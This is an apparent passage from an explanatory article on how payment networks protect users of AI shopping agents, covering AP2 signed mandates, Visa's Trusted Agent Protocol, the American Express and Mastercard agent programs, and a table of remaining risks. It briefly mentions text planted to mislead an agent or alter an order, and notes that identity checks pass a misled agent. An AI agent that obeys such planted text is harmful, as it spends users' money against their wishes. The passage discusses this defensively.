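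The protection has probably rarely been tested. When American Express announced it, company executive Luke Gebb said there had "probably been as many press releases" about agent purchases as actual transactions, according to Fortune (2026). Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) reports that in October the company introduced a framework for checking a customer's intent before an agent pays. The next month it warned customers that agents signing in with their credentials might lose access, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). Like JPMorgan, American Express seems to want agents to use a channel it controls.

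### How signed purchase instructions work

A refund for an agent's error requires evidence of what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates that evidence with digital signatures. The user's device signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed. If someone changed "$300" to "$500" after the user signed, the check would fail.

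AP2 calls these signed messages mandates. When the user is present, the purchase works roughly as follows:

1. The user asks for a black desk chair for no more than $300, and the agent records the request in an Intent Mandate.
2. The agent finds a chair, and the shop prepares a cart with the exact item and price.
3. The user approves the cart, which creates a signed Cart Mandate.
4. The companies handling the payment check the mandates and can keep them as evidence for a later dispute.

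For an autonomous purchase, the user signs the Intent Mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The agent can then buy without asking again if the purchase meets those conditions.

The signatures make it harder for planted text to change an order after the user has approved it. They protect less against an earlier attack, because a cart containing a flimsy chair can still match every signed condition. They also don't show whether the user read the cart before approving it, and Yan's experiment suggests that many people approve extras they never requested.

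A signed record could prove that the agent ignored a request for a black chair, or that the user approved a white one, so it helps whichever side is right. Shops also have good reason to want one, and Chargeflow advises them to keep a signed consent record for every agent order.

### How the networks identify an agent

A shop also needs to know whether the program at its checkout is a legitimate agent. An agent running in a data center lacks the typing rhythm and familiar device used in online card checks, so the card issuer may ask for a one-time passcode that the agent cannot receive, and the purchase fails.

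Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in late 2025, gives the shop other things to check. FBT Gibbons describes three:

- The Agent Recognition Signature proves that Visa has approved the agent.
- The Consumer Identity object links the agent to a customer profile the shop already has.
- The Payment Container Signature is a kind of digital fingerprint of the payment details, which would no longer match if someone changed them.

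The system can also reject a purchase that exceeds the user's limits before the request reaches the issuer, and it records the attempt.

Mastercard's Agent Pay and American Express also rely on registered agents. American Express's software kit combines registration with tokens, a record of the customer's intent, and cart details, according to The Paypers' *American Express launches ACE Developer Kit and Agent Purchase Protection*.

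Identity checks help keep out impostors, but an approved agent can still make a bad choice. An agent misled by planted text would also normally pass them, because it is still the same approved agent.

### Which worries the safeguards address

Most of these safeguards deal with theft or clear departures from the user's instructions. They do much less about bad judgment or the use of personal data.

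| Worry | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the card details | Tokens, one-time cards and the legal limits on liability | Card numbers typed into a chat, and attacks that stay within a token's limits |
| The agent pays a fake shop | Credit card rights for undelivered goods | Weaker rights for debit cards, and usually none for stablecoins |
| The agent buys the wrong item | Signed instructions, returns and American Express's refund | Vague requests, final sales and most other cards |
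| The agent pays a poor price | A spending limit | Overpaying below the limit |
| The agent shares personal data | Sharing less with the agent, and general consumer protection law | Most uses of the data the agent already has |

A spending limit does little to protect a user from a poor price. If an agent pays $300, within its limit, for a chair that another shop sells for $240, the signature is valid and the shop has delivered as agreed, so the user has no obvious way to recover the extra $60. An agent company that secretly favored certain shops might be acting deceptively, but a single user would struggle to prove it.

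Neither regulation's liability limits cover the harm from sharing personal data. An agent needs some data to shop well, and the Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of one that uses details of a customer's family and health to choose dental floss. Tokens hide the card number, but they don't hide a person's health questions, which Stanford Law School says an agent could use to recommend products.

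Some of the safeguards require sharing more information about the customer. Through Visa's protocol, a shop can learn which customer an agent represents, and American Express needs the user's purchase instructions before it will refund an agent's mistake. Those instructions can reveal private information, such as a medical condition when the user asks for a chair suitable for someone recovering from back surgery. Companies could reduce the risk by recording only the details needed to settle a dispute, such as the type of chair and the maximum price, and deleting them once the dispute period ends.
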